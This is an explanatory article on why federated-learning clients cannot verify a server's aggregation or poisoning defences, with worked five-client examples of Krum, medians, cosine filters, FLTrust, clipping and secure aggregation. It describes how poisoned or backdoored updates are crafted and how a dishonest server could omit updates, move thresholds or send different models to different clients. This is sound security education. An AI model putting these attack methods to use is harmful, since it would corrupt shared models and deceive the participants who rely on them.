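# Why federated learning clients cannot check the server's aggregation or defence, and what verification would require

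## What the server does in a round of federated learning

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. The model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model makes fewer mistakes on example data. Ordinarily a company gathers the examples in one place and trains there. In federated learning, each owner (a phone, a hospital, a bank) trains on its own examples and sends a central server only the changes it would make to the parameters. The server combines these changes and sends out an updated model.

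McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the technique in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phone keyboards and photo apps in mind, and called the data owners clients. Client i's update, $u_i$, is the list of changes it sends, with one entry for each of the model's d parameters. Even a small image classifier in their experiments had 1,663,370 parameters, so d easily reaches the millions. They also acknowledged that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required". How much trust is required, and whether clients could replace any of it with a check, depends on what the server does with the updates.

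### One round, step by step

Training goes in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, give a template that covers most systems:

1. The server selects clients for the round. A phone typically qualifies only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current model, w, and a training program.
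3. Each client runs the program on its own data, starting from w, and ends with a slightly different model $w_i$. Its update is the difference, $u_i = w_i - w$.
4. The clients send their updates, and the server applies an aggregation rule, a function that turns the n updates of the round into one combined update. Any filtering of suspicious updates happens here. The server may also stop waiting for slow clients once enough have reported.
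5. The server adds the combined update to w. The result is the new model, which goes out to clients in the next round.

Avent and colleagues put the usual scale for phones at 50 to 5,000 devices a round and 500 to 10,000 rounds, over one to ten days. The server alone chooses which phones take part and when to stop waiting for them, so it has considerable influence over the result before it does any arithmetic.

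The best-known aggregation rule is federated averaging. If client i trained on $m_i$ examples, and m is the total over all clients in the round, then

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{m_i}{m}\, u_i .$$

A client with twice as many examples counts twice as much, and if all clients hold equally many, the sum is the plain average of the updates. The updates are weighted this way so that, if every client takes exactly one training step on all its data, the weighted average equals the step a central trainer holding everyone's data would have taken. Federated averaging no longer matches that step exactly because it lets each client take many steps before it reports, but in the experiments of McMahan and colleagues this cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

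### Phones and institutions

In practice, federated learning on phones has little in common with federated learning in hospitals, although these five steps are described in much the same way for both.

In cross-device federated learning, the clients are phones and other small devices, up to billions of them in principle. Avent and colleagues note that each client will probably take part only once in training a given model, that the server does not address clients by a fixed identity, and that 5% or more of the devices in a round can be expected to drop out. The operator is the technology company behind the app or operating system, since nobody else can reach that many users. Google has trained models this way for Gboard, its Android keyboard, and Apple has done so for Siri.

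Cross-silo federated learning joins organisations, typically between two and a hundred of them, though Korneev and Ramon (2024), in *Sok*, stretch the term to several thousand. The clients know each other's identities, have capable computers, stay for the whole of training and have reputations to lose. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on such projects. Every deployment they came across had a single trusted coordinator that handled aggregation, contracting and onboarding. The coordinator was usually the client leading the consortium, though a software platform sometimes took on part of the job. So the server may well belong to an organisation that also trains on its own data in the same round.

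Legal contracts hold these consortia together. Kuo and colleagues point out that a contract gives the clients a means of retaliation but no defence against an attack. One interviewee from a financial organisation said that outside partners wanted to talk only to the coordinator, not to each other. This is convenient for everyone, but it leaves the clients with no habit of exchanging information.

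Google has moved Gboard away from the template. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe a system in which phones upload encrypted training data and the server trains on it in attested hardware, meaning processors that can produce a signed statement of which program they are running. They write that in the older system, where phones computed the updates, owners could with substantial effort inspect the program on the phone but could not verify the logic on the server.

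### Five clients, one of them dishonest

Take a model with only two parameters and a round with five clients, each holding the same number of examples. They send these updates:

| Client | Update | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 2.24 |
| B | (2, 1) | 2.24 |
| C | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| D | (2, 2) | 2.83 |
| E | (−6, 4) | 7.21 |

Clients A to D are honest, and their updates generally increase both parameters. Client E sends a poisoned update, crafted to damage the model. Federated averaging gives (0, 2). The four honest updates alone would have averaged (1.5, 1.5), so E has cancelled all movement in the first parameter.

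Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server combines updates by any fixed weighted sum, one dishonest participant can force the result to be whatever it likes. To make the average of five updates equal a target U, E sends 5U minus the sum of the other four. The honest updates add up to (6, 6), so for the target (0, 2), E sends (0, 10) − (6, 6) = (−6, 4). The attacker in the proof knows the other updates. An attacker that has to guess their sum misses its target by only a fifth of the error in its guess.

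An attacker might want to make the model perform badly, but a backdoor is more worrying. A backdoored model works normally except on inputs that carry a trigger the attacker chose, so ordinary accuracy tests would not catch it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, give the example of a self-driving car that reads a stop sign with a certain sticker on it as a speed limit.

### How servers limit a poisoned update

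A defence is the part of the aggregation rule that removes, shrinks or down-weights suspicious updates. Dozens exist, and the ones below come up most often. Applying them to the five updates shows how differently they behave.

Norm clipping puts a ceiling M on an update's length (its norm). The server scales any longer update down to length M and leaves its direction alone:

$$u_i' = \frac{u_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert u_i\rVert / M)} .$$

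Averaging dilutes a single poisoned update, so attackers multiply theirs to compensate, which makes these *boosted* updates long. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) sets out the rule of capping each update's length for this reason. With a cap of M = 3, only E's update shrinks, to (−2.50, 1.66), and the average becomes (0.70, 1.53). E's update still pulls the average in its direction. A lower cap would help, but in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), the combination of low caps and heavy random noise that stopped a backdoor also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its ordinary task.

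The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean handle each parameter separately. For the median, the server sorts the n values that clients sent for a parameter and takes the middle one. For the trimmed mean, it discards the k largest and k smallest values and averages the rest, where k should be at least the number of dishonest clients and must be below n/2. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses both methods, where "Byzantine" describes participants that may behave in any way. Here the median is (1, 2), and the trimmed mean with k = 1 is (1.33, 1.67).

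Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one client's update and discards the rest. It scores each update only on its nearest neighbours, because two colluding clients can defeat a rule that picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One sends a distant update that drags the centre of the group away, and the other sends the new centre. To withstand f dishonest clients out of n, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 closest others and selects the update with the lowest sum. Its guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, which just holds for n = 5 and f = 1, where each score is the sum of two squared distances. E scores 53 + 58 = 111, and the other four all score exactly 2. Blanchard and colleagues specify in a footnote that ties go to the smallest identifier, so Krum returns A's update, (1, 2). A common variant, Multi-Krum,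 averages several of the best-scoring updates instead.

A cosine-similarity filter looks at direction. The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, use a version with four steps:

1. Scale every update to the same length.
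2. Add the scaled updates to get a reference direction.
3. Compute each update's cosine similarity with that reference, and drop the update if the similarity falls below a threshold.
4. Average the remaining updates at their original lengths.

In the example, the similarities are 0.998 for A, 0.836 for B, 0.967 for both C and D, and 0.062 for E. With a threshold of 0.5, the server drops E and gets (1.5, 1.5), the same result the honest clients would have produced alone.

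Without the scaling in step 1, the reference would be the raw sum, (0, 10), which E has largely shaped. E's similarity with that reference is 0.555 and B's is 0.447, so the same threshold would help the attacker by keeping the poisoned update and dropping an honest one. The server would then return (−0.5, 2.25). Lesaignoux and colleagues also offer a variant that uses the mean of the similarities as its threshold. With scaling, that threshold would be 0.766 here and give the same outcome as the original one, but they warn that it can exclude up to half the clients when all are honest.

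Norm clipping compares each update with a fixed limit, and the other rules so far compare clients with each other. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) compares clients with an update the server computes itself. The server collects a small clean dataset, the root dataset, and trains on it each round to get its own update $u_0$. Each client's trust score is the cosine similarity between $u_i$ and $u_0$, with negative values set to zero. The server then rescales every update to the length of $u_0$ and takes the average weighted by trust score. Suppose the server's own update is (1, 1). The scores are 0.949 for A and B, 1 for C and D, and 0 for E, whose cosine similarity is slightly negative. The result is (0.975, 0.975), which is shorter than the filter's (1.5, 1.5) because FLTrust rescales every update to the server's length.

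This outside reference helps when many clients are dishonest, because comparisons among clients then become unreliable. On one version of a standard handwritten-digit task, Cao and colleagues found that an attack designed against Krum raised the error rate under Krum from 0.10 to 0.90. FLTrust kept the error rate at 0.04 even with 60% of the clients colluding, using fewer than 100 root examples. FLTrust works less well if the root data differ too much from the clients' data. Since the root dataset stays with the server, nobody else can recompute the trust scores, even with every client's update.

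None of these rules is a settled choice. Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences in 2,040 settings. In their assessment, rules built on robust statistics, such as Krum and the median, miss the more complex attacks, while rules that look for outliers can be less effective against small, careful perturbations. An honest operator therefore has reason to adjust thresholds or switch rules.

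The defences all assume that the server can be trusted. Blanchard and colleagues state that the server is reliable, and Cao and colleagues allow an attacker to control clients but rule out a compromised server. Their results therefore apply only if the server runs the rule as written.

### Secure aggregation, and why it blocks the filter

To run any of these filters the usual way, the server must read each update, and updates reveal private data. McMahan and colleagues mention a simple kind of text model in which the non-zero entries of an update reveal exactly which words the user has typed. It is much harder to learn a client's private data from a sum over many clients. Secure aggregation is a protocol that gives the server only the sum.

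The standard construction, which *DisAgg* (2026) credits to Bonawitz and colleagues in 2017, hides updates with random masks that cancel when the updates are added. Suppose C and D do all their arithmetic so that it wraps around at 100, as a clock's does at 12. They agree on a random pair of numbers that the server does not know, say (40, 75). C adds the pair to its update, (1, 1), and sends (41, 76). D subtracts it from its update, (2, 2), and sends (62, 27). Either message alone looks like random numbers. The server adds them to get (103, 103), which wraps around to (3, 3), the true sum of the two updates. In the full protocol, each client shares masks with others in the same way, and all the masks cancel in the total. Real systems first round the parameters to whole numbers and wrap at a far larger value, 2³² or more, which according to *DisAgg* barely reduces model quality. They also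 need extra steps to remove the masks of clients that drop out midway.

With secure aggregation over all five clients, the server learns only the sum of their updates, (0, 10). It can divide by five and get (0, 2), but it cannot drop E, because five honest clients that each sent (0, 2) would have produced the same sum. The sum also doesn't give the server the separate values it needs for a median, the distances between updates it needs for Krum, or the direction of each update it needs for a cosine filter.

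Researchers have found partial ways around this. *PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which the protocol enforces a bound on each hidden update, usually on its norm, which amounts to little more than clipping. *SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) splits the clients into random subgroups and lets the server see each subgroup's sum. With A and B in one group and C, D and E in the other, the server would see (3, 3) and (−3, 7). It could tell that something is wrong in the larger group but not which client is responsible, and discarding that group would also discard the updates from C and D. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) mentions PEAR, which computes similarity signals while the updates stay encrypted. Without such schemes, the operator has to choose between a server that can filter updates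 and one that cannot read them.

### Three cryptographic tools

Most proposals for checking a server use three standard tools. A commitment is a short value that a client computes from its update and hands over. It hides the update but prevents the client from later claiming that the update was a different one. Only the holder of a secret key can compute a digital signature for a given message, but anyone can check it with the matching public key, so the signature shows who sent the message and that nobody has altered it since. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden values is true without revealing anything else about them, and a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement.

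### What each side sees

Suppose the five clients send their updates in the clear and the server runs the cosine filter with a threshold of 0.5. The server has everything it needs to redo the calculation. Client D, an honest client whose update the server accepted, has only two pairs of numbers and cannot tell from them whether the filter ran.

| | The server | Client D |
|---|---|---|
| Model at the start of the round | Yes | Yes, the copy it downloaded |
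| Clients in the round | A, B, C, D, E | Itself; the others only if the server publishes a list |
| D's update | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Other clients' updates | (1, 2), (2, 1), (1, 1), (−6, 4) | None |
| Similarities | 0.998, 0.836, 0.967, 0.967, 0.062 | None, not even its own |
| Clients dropped | E | Unknown |
| Combined update | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5), found by subtracting the old model from the new one |

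## Why a client's own evidence cannot settle the question

Client D knows only its own update $u_D$, the combined update $y$, and whatever the operator has published about the aggregation rule for the round. Kasyap and colleagues note that clients usually trust the server to aggregate honestly.

The aggregation rule needs all n updates. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) points out that Krum and the trimmed mean presuppose a coordinator that sees every contribution. D has only one input and the output y, so it can prove that the server cheated only if no updates from the other clients could have led an honest server to y. Since some of those clients may be dishonest, D also has to allow for updates that no sensible client would send.

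### Plain averaging fits every output

If the server averages n updates of equal weight, client i can work out what the others must have sent in total:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} u_j = n\,y - u_i .$$

Some set of updates from the other clients always satisfies this. Each of them could have sent $(n y - u_i)/(n-1)$, or one of them could have made up the whole difference alone. Suppose the server returns (1000, −1000) to D. D would be right to be suspicious, but if the other four clients had each sent (1249.5, −1250.5), an honest server that only averages would have returned the same result.

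The same arithmetic let E steer the average in the five-client example. If one client can force any result, the server can attribute whatever result it reports to a single client. Unequal weights change only the coefficients in the equation.

### Most defences fit every output too

A defence that stops a single client from dictating the result does not necessarily let a client rule out any outputs. Suppose the rule returns y whenever n − 1 clients all send y, whatever the last client sends. Then client i can never refute an output, because the other clients might all have sent whatever y the server returned.

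The median has this property for three or more clients, because n − 1 of the n values in each coordinate are equal, so the median equals that shared value. The trimmed mean has it if it discards at least one value at each end, because any value that differs from the rest is either the largest or the smallest.

Krum scores each update by its distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. Each copy of y has n − 2 identical neighbours, which is enough for a score of zero. The lone update differs from all the others and scores more than zero, so Krum selects a copy of y. Multi-Krum also returns y as long as it averages no more than n − 1 updates, and the usual choices, n − f and n − f − 2, are both within that limit.

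A more general result covers rules that nobody has checked one by one. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses defences through a condition called (f, κ)-robustness. A rule F meets it if, for any inputs and any set S of n − f of them,

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average over S. In words, the output may stray from the average of the honest clients only in proportion to how much those clients disagree. The median satisfies the condition, and *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) gives the constant κ for the trimmed mean. Now let n − 1 clients send y, with f at least 1, and choose S from among them. They don't disagree at all, so the right-hand side is zero and the output has to be y, however large κ is. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*,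 leave this case out of their own robustness measure as being of little interest, because "any reasonable aggregation rule should output the common value".

A defence that tolerates one dishonest client cannot let any single client's update matter when the rest agree, because it cannot identify which clients are honest. The better it protects the model from D, the less D can learn from the model about how the server treated D's update.

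The cosine filter with a fixed threshold differs because it checks direction but not length. If D sends (2, 2) and the others all send (0.1, 0.1), all five updates point the same way, so the filter keeps them all and their average is (0.48, 0.48). D can rule out an output of (0.1, 0.1). With a threshold of 0.5, every update the filter keeps lies within 60 degrees of the reference direction, and so does their average. If that average points exactly D's way, D's own update must have passed, and the other kept updates cannot have cancelled any of it. The filter averages at most five updates, so the result must have a length of at least 2.83/5, or about 0.57. This lets D rule out only short outputs that point roughly its way. An output at right angles to D's update, or opposed to it, could have any length, since the filter would drop D if the other four updates pointed that way.

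### A public length limit is the useful exception

If the server clips every update to a public length M before averaging, the average cannot be longer than M. A client that receives a longer combined update has proof that something is wrong.

A client that knows how many updates went into the average can do a little better. The other clipped updates add up to a vector no longer than (n − 1)M, so an honest result must satisfy

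$$\lVert n\,y - u_i' \rVert \le (n-1)M ,$$

where $u_i'$ is the client's own update after clipping. With M = 3 and five clients, D's possible outputs fill a disc of radius 2.4 around (0.4, 0.4). D can therefore reject (−2, −2), although its length is 2.83 and thus below the limit. With a thousand clients the disc would have a radius of 2.997 and a centre at (0.002, 0.002), and D's own update would hardly sharpen the test.

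Clipping also helps with some defences. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023) shows that Krum never returns anything longer than its longest input, which follows because Krum returns one of its inputs. The coordinate-wise median can be longer than every input: the updates (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) each have length 1.41, but their median, (1, 1, 1), has length 1.73. A client can still use a slightly looser limit of √2·M for the median, because in every coordinate at least half the clients must have sent a value at least as large in absolute value as the median.

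The limit does not constrain a dishonest server very much. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) found that under federated averaging with 50 clients per round, the average cosine similarity between clients' updates falls close to zero after a small number of rounds. If 50 updates of length M are at right angles to each other, their average has a length of only M/√50, or about 0.14M. The server could return an update seven times as long, in any direction, and stay within the limit.

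Noise weakens the test further. In many systems, the server adds random noise to the clipped average to provide differential privacy, a formal limit on how much the model reveals about any one participant. Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, trained a word-prediction model of 10 million parameters this way, with a clipping limit of 15 and noise of 0.01. If 0.01 is the standard deviation for each parameter, the noise has a length of about 0.01 × √10,000,000 ≈ 32, more than twice the clipping limit. A client could then object only if the combined update were longer than about 47 (15 + 32).

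### Three explanations for one result

Suppose the five clients have agreed on Multi-Krum, set to average the four updates with the lowest scores. On the updates they actually sent, the rule drops E and returns (1.5, 1.5). But the server also leaves out D and returns the average of A, B and C, which is (4/3, 4/3). D sees its own update, (2, 2), and this result, and it would have seen the same in every row of the table.

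| What happened to D's update | What the others sent | Correct result | Was the server honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server counted it | A, B and C: (10/9, 10/9) each; E: (−6, 4) | (4/3, 4/3), without E | Yes |
| The rule excluded it | A, B, C and E: (4/3, 4/3) each | (4/3, 4/3), without D | Yes |
| The server dropped it against the rule | A: (1, 2); B: (2, 1); C: (1, 1); E: (−6, 4) | (1.5, 1.5), without E | No |

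In the second row, D's update scores 1.78 and the other four score zero, so an honest server drops D even though nobody in that round did anything wrong. The third row shows what really happened.

If the clients had agreed on the cosine filter with a threshold of 0.5, D could have ruled out the explanation in the second row, because (4/3, 4/3) points in exactly the same direction as its own update. The first explanation would still be possible, for instance if the other four clients had each sent (7/6, 7/6). D would then know that the server had either counted its update or cheated, but not which, so its original question would remain open.

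The second row matters most in practice. Under plain averaging, D could treat a missing update as misconduct unless D reported too late for the round. With a defence, exclusion is normal and can happen to an honest client whose data are unusual. So even if D could establish that its update was missing, that would not prove misconduct.

The operator is also unlikely to tell D that the filter has rejected its update. Lesaignoux and colleagues, whose protocol is meant to make the server auditable, deliberately hide which clients the filter rejected, and even how many, from everyone but the server. They have a good reason, since an attacker who learns which updates fail can craft the next one to fall just inside the threshold, but this also prevents honest clients from learning that their own updates were rejected.

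### Testing the model on local data

A client can still test the new model on its own data, and a hospital whose model suddenly performs badly on its patients has reason to complain.

Honest aggregation also produces models that serve some clients badly. Yu and colleagues trained next-word prediction on posts from 80,000 Reddit users and compared the shared model with the model each user could train alone. The shared model was worse for 9.22% of users under plain averaging, 21.16% with clipping and noise for privacy, and 52.15% with the median as the aggregation rule. On an image task split among 100 participants, the same three methods left 1, 11 and 34 participants worse off, respectively. So under the median, most of the Reddit users would have received a worse model than they could train alone, even from an honest server.

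A sharper test would compare models trained with and without the client. The survey *Federated Unlearning* (2024) reports such a comparison for three image datasets, each divided among the clients once evenly and once unevenly. On general test data, including the client changed the accuracy by between −1.8 and +3.7 points, and in two of the six cases it made the model slightly less accurate. *Private Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Extracting Vaccine Adverse Event Mentions* (2021) removed one manufacturer at a time from a group of ten vaccine manufacturers. The scores of the remaining manufacturers rose or fell by a few points at most, except for a few manufacturers with very little data.

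Differences of this size are hard for one client to detect. If a hospital measures 70% accuracy on 400 test cases, the standard error is about 2.3 points. *A Practical Recipe for Federated Learning Under Statistical Heterogeneity Experimental Design* (2023) adds that accuracy under federated averaging varies over the last ten rounds of training even when nothing is wrong, and that the measured value depends on the amount of test data. Clients may also disagree about which model is better. According to *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning* (2022), any two clients may rank the same set of training configurations differently because their data differ.

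The model's accuracy on the client's own *training* data is a much stronger signal. In the same experiments in *Federated Unlearning*, it rose by 10 to 31 points when the client took part, and on one dataset of bird images it went from 68% to 99.5%. Neural networks partly memorise their training examples, and accuracy on the client's examples jumped in the rounds when the client participated. A client doesn't need a second model to notice this, because it can compare the model's accuracy on its training examples with the accuracy on similar examples it kept back.

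This is real evidence, and a client that has never seen such a jump over many rounds should probably ask questions. But the jump shows only that the model has learned from the client's data, not that the server followed the rule. A server could include every honest update and add a backdoor of its own, and the jump would still be there. A missing jump may mean that the filter worked as intended. The effect of a client's data can also last after its updates stop. In a simulation with 500 clients and evenly distributed data, one client left halfway through 100 rounds, and the model stayed better on its data until the end than a model that had never included it. A server could presumably stop counting such a client's updates without any sudden drop for the client to notice. With unevenly distributed data, the difference disappeared after a few rounds.

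### Looking for one's own update

A client could search the combined update for its own contribution instead of testing the model's behaviour. Under plain averaging that contribution is $u_i/n$, which seems too small to find among a hundred others.

A client may be able to detect its own update in the sum. Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, studied this problem from the server's side. Their attacker sees only the sum of the updates and must decide which of two candidate updates a given client submitted. On two standard datasets, its false positive and false negative rates could both be small at the same time. They conclude that when updates have many parameters, adding other independent updates does not hide one of them well. A client also has the sum, up to a factor of n, so in principle it could use the same method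 to look for its own update.

But besides the sum, their attacker must know how the sum of the other updates is distributed, or be able to draw samples from that distribution, and a client has neither the others' data nor their updates. Their analysis also assumes that the updates are independent and that nobody has added the noise they recommend as a remedy.

How much the missing knowledge matters depends on how similar the updates are. Suppose all updates are equally long and any two have cosine similarity ρ. Client i measures how far the combined update extends in the direction of $u_i$, as a fraction of $u_i$'s length. If the server averaged all n updates, the answer is

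$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n},$$

and if it left client i out, the answer is simply ρ. The gap between the two is (1 − ρ)/n. With 50 clients and ρ = 0, the client has to tell 0.02 from 0, which is feasible if it can count on ρ being zero. With ρ = 0.9 it has to tell 0.902 from 0.9, and it has no means of knowing ρ to three decimals.

Published measurements of the similarity between clients' updates differ. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* reports near-zero similarities, which favour the test, but these are averages over all pairs of clients. If the individual similarities scatter around zero by as much as 0.1, the scatter over 49 other clients adds up to about 0.7 of the client's own contribution, which is nearly enough to hide it. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) reports the unfavourable case, in which clients with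 similar data have almost identical update directions under federated averaging. So the test works best for clients with unusual data, whose updates a defence is also most likely to reject.

*Toward Understanding the Influence of Individual Clients in Federated Learning* (2020) explains that the clean way to measure a client's influence is to train the model again without that client and compare. No single client can do this, since it would need everyone else's data. A client can make its trace in the model easier to find by planting a deliberate signal, as Qin, Yang and Tang (2026) propose in *Repurposing Backdoors for Good*. They amplify their signal tenfold so that it survives the averaging.

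A server that reads updates in the clear could fool even a reliable test, because it knows $u_i$. It can take whatever combined update it prefers, add $u_i/n$, and send the result to client i alone. Client i would then find the trace it was looking for. Under Krum the test is of little use even when the server is honest, because the server returns a single client's update and all the others normally find no trace of theirs.

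### What the operator keeps to itself

So far D has known the rule, the threshold and the clipping limit, but often it won't. An operator has the same reason to keep thresholds secret as to keep rejections secret, and if M isn't public, D loses its one reliable check.

Private reference data have a similar effect. In FLTrust, no client knows the server's own update, $u_0$. Suppose the server returns (3, −1) to D. If $u_0$ was (2.24, −2.24), it was at right angles to D's update, so D's trust score was zero. If the other four clients sent (3, −1), each scored 0.894, and rescaling left their updates unchanged because $u_0$ has the same length, so the correct result is (3, −1). D can find a $u_0$ that would explain any non-zero output, so D cannot check the result using FLTrust's published formula without the server's reference data.

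A server that adds random noise to the model can also hide a deliberate change in the noise. The server draws the noise, and a client that receives the noisy model cannot separate the noise from the average. With the figures from Yu and colleagues, the noise vector has length 31.6, and a deliberate push of length 1 in a chosen direction would lengthen it by less than 0.02. No client knows the underlying average closely enough to notice that difference.

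### Comparing notes

Clients can check a plain average by pooling their updates only if all of them take part. If A, B, C and D share their updates, they know that these add up to (6, 6). An average of (4/3, 4/3) would then mean that E had sent (2/3, 2/3), which is a reasonable update. As long as one client stays outside the group, it could have sent whatever makes the server's result correct.

Refuting a defence's output takes fewer clients, but still more than f if the defence is (f, κ)-robust. Such a rule returns y whenever n − f clients send y, and a group of f clients or fewer cannot rule out that all the others sent y. With five clients, the median tolerates two dishonest ones, and three clients together can rule out some results. A, B and D sent 1, 2 and 2 for the first parameter and 2, 1 and 2 for the second, so both medians must lie between 1 and 2, whatever C and E sent. A result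 of (3, 0) would prove to them that the server had cheated, but (1.9, 1.1) would not, because C and E could have sent values that produce it.

If all clients pooled their updates, they could recompute the median, Krum or the cosine filter, but they would reveal to each other the updates that secure aggregation is meant to hide.

Clients would also need a way to reach each other that does not run through the server. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows that a malicious server can send different models to different clients, so clients must check that they received the same model before they compare results. Phones that take part once and have no fixed identity have no such channel. The verification protocol in *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators*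 (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) has to provide one. A trusted party sets up the system, and each client publishes its identity and a verification key on a public bulletin board before training starts.

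## What the server could do, and what a protocol must establish

A protocol that lets clients check the server must give them evidence they cannot gather alone, and the evidence needed depends on how the server might cheat. Lesaignoux and colleagues allow for a server that departs from the agreed procedure in any way. They say it could report a result that does not follow from the updates; alter the similarity scores, thresholds or selection decisions; or omit, replace or re-weight updates. The server also chooses who takes part, hands out the model and often adds the privacy noise, and it can cheat at any of these.

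### Why a server would cheat

Korneev and Ramon suggest two motives for cheating in federated learning, biasing the result and saving computation. Saving computation is a weak motive for skipping a simple filter. Krum on 50 updates of 1,663,370 parameters needs 1,225 pairwise distances, or about two billion squared differences, which an ordinary computer finishes in seconds. An operator would save more by skipping computationally heavy steps such as encryption.

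A biased result can be worth money. Zhang and Yu (2022), in *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning*, point out that the server may select the participants, judge what each one contributed and distribute the payments, and that it might break the rules for its own benefit. If one member of a consortium runs the server, it could also drop a competitor's updates so that the shared model learns little from the competitor's data.

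The server could also return a wrong result under an honest operator, because an intruder has taken it over or the software has a bug. If a programmer mistakenly sets k = 0 in the trimmed mean, the server returns the plain average of the five example updates, (0, 2), instead of (1.33, 1.67), and no client would notice. A check on the result catches a bug as readily as fraud, which is probably the best reason for an honest operator to want one.

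### Deviations and what blocks them

The examples in the table use the five clients from before, with the cosine filter and a threshold of 0.5. The correct result is (1.5, 1.5).

| What the server does | Example | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Omits an update | Leaves out D and filters the rest: (1.33, 1.33) | An agreed, closed set of inputs |
| Replaces an update | Uses (8, 8) for D's (2, 2): (3, 3) | Commitments that clients sign |
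| Inserts an update | Adds (8, 8) from nobody: (2.8, 2.8) | Signatures from registered clients only, one per round |
| Replays an old update | Uses D's update from the last round, (4, 4): (2, 2) | Signatures that cover the round number |
| Skips the filter | Returns the plain average: (0, 2) | A proof that the server ran the rule |
| Moves the threshold | Uses 0.9 and drops B as well: (1.33, 1.67) | Parameters fixed before the updates arrive |
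| Alters the model afterwards | Computes (1.5, 1.5), then adds a backdoor | Clients that apply the proven result themselves |
| Equivocates | Sends D one model and the others another | One published output that all clients compare |
| Invents clients | Adds four copies of E: (−3.25, 3.13) | Registration that the server does not control |
| Leaves out promised noise | Returns exactly (1.5, 1.5) | Randomness that the server commits to and cannot choose alone |

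The moved threshold is the hardest of these to call cheating, because each step of the calculation is correct. A server that sets the threshold after seeing the similarities can pick a value specifically to exclude B. An incomplete rule gives the server the same freedom. Under Krum, the updates from A, B, C and D tie for the lowest score of 2, so without a fixed way of breaking ties the server could return any of the four and call the result Krum.

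A server can also aggregate honestly throughout training and then alter the final model. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studies this attack. Clients can compare the size of the last change with the changes in earlier rounds. In the paper's experiment, the last change was two to three times the usual size, which the paper calls a coarse signal. A smaller alteration would presumably go unnoticed. Clients do better if they compute the new model themselves from the verified combined update. Pasquini and colleagues observe in a footnote that verifying the aggregate is meaningless if the server alone applies it to the model.

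### Different models for different clients

Equivocation means sending different clients different versions of a message or model that should be the same for all of them. It does harm even when every sum is correct, as Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated for secure aggregation. A client's update depends on the model it started from, so a server that chooses the models indirectly controls the updates. In the simplest version of the attack, the server sends the genuine model to its target and sends everyone else a model crafted so that training produces an update of zeros. If D is the target, secure aggregation adds four zero updates to D's update of (2, 2), and the server receives D's exact update as the sum.

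The number of other clients makes no difference, and the server doesn't need any of them to collude with it. Even a perfect secure aggregation protocol would not help, because the security proofs for such protocols take the honest clients' inputs as given, and in federated learning the server has influenced those inputs.

The clients with zero updates could notice something was wrong, but the target could not. In a subtler version, the server tampers with only a few parameters (two in an experiment with an image classifier) and learns whether a particular example is in the data the target is training on. It was right about 99% of the time when the target trained on up to 128 examples at once. Clients could not reliably detect this version because honest updates also contain many zeros.

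In one of the two repairs Pasquini and colleagues propose, each client signs a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the model does) of the model it received and sends the signed hash to the other clients through the server. Any client that sees a mismatch aborts. The server can't forge the signatures, but the exchange generally adds a round of communication.

The other repair builds the comparison into the masks. Clients C and D used to share the random pair (40, 75), but now each derives the pair from their shared secret and the model it received. If D received a different model from C, it might derive (13, 58). C still sends (41, 76), but D sends (89, 44), and these add up to (30, 20) after wrapping around at 100. The true sum is (3, 3), so the server learns nothing useful, because the masks no longer cancel. This repair needs no additional round.

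Both repairs require clients to know each other's public keys. They establish only that clients received the same model, so a server can still send the same crafted model to everyone. In asynchronous training, clients start from different versions of the model by design, so there is no single model to compare. Pasquini and colleagues left that case open.

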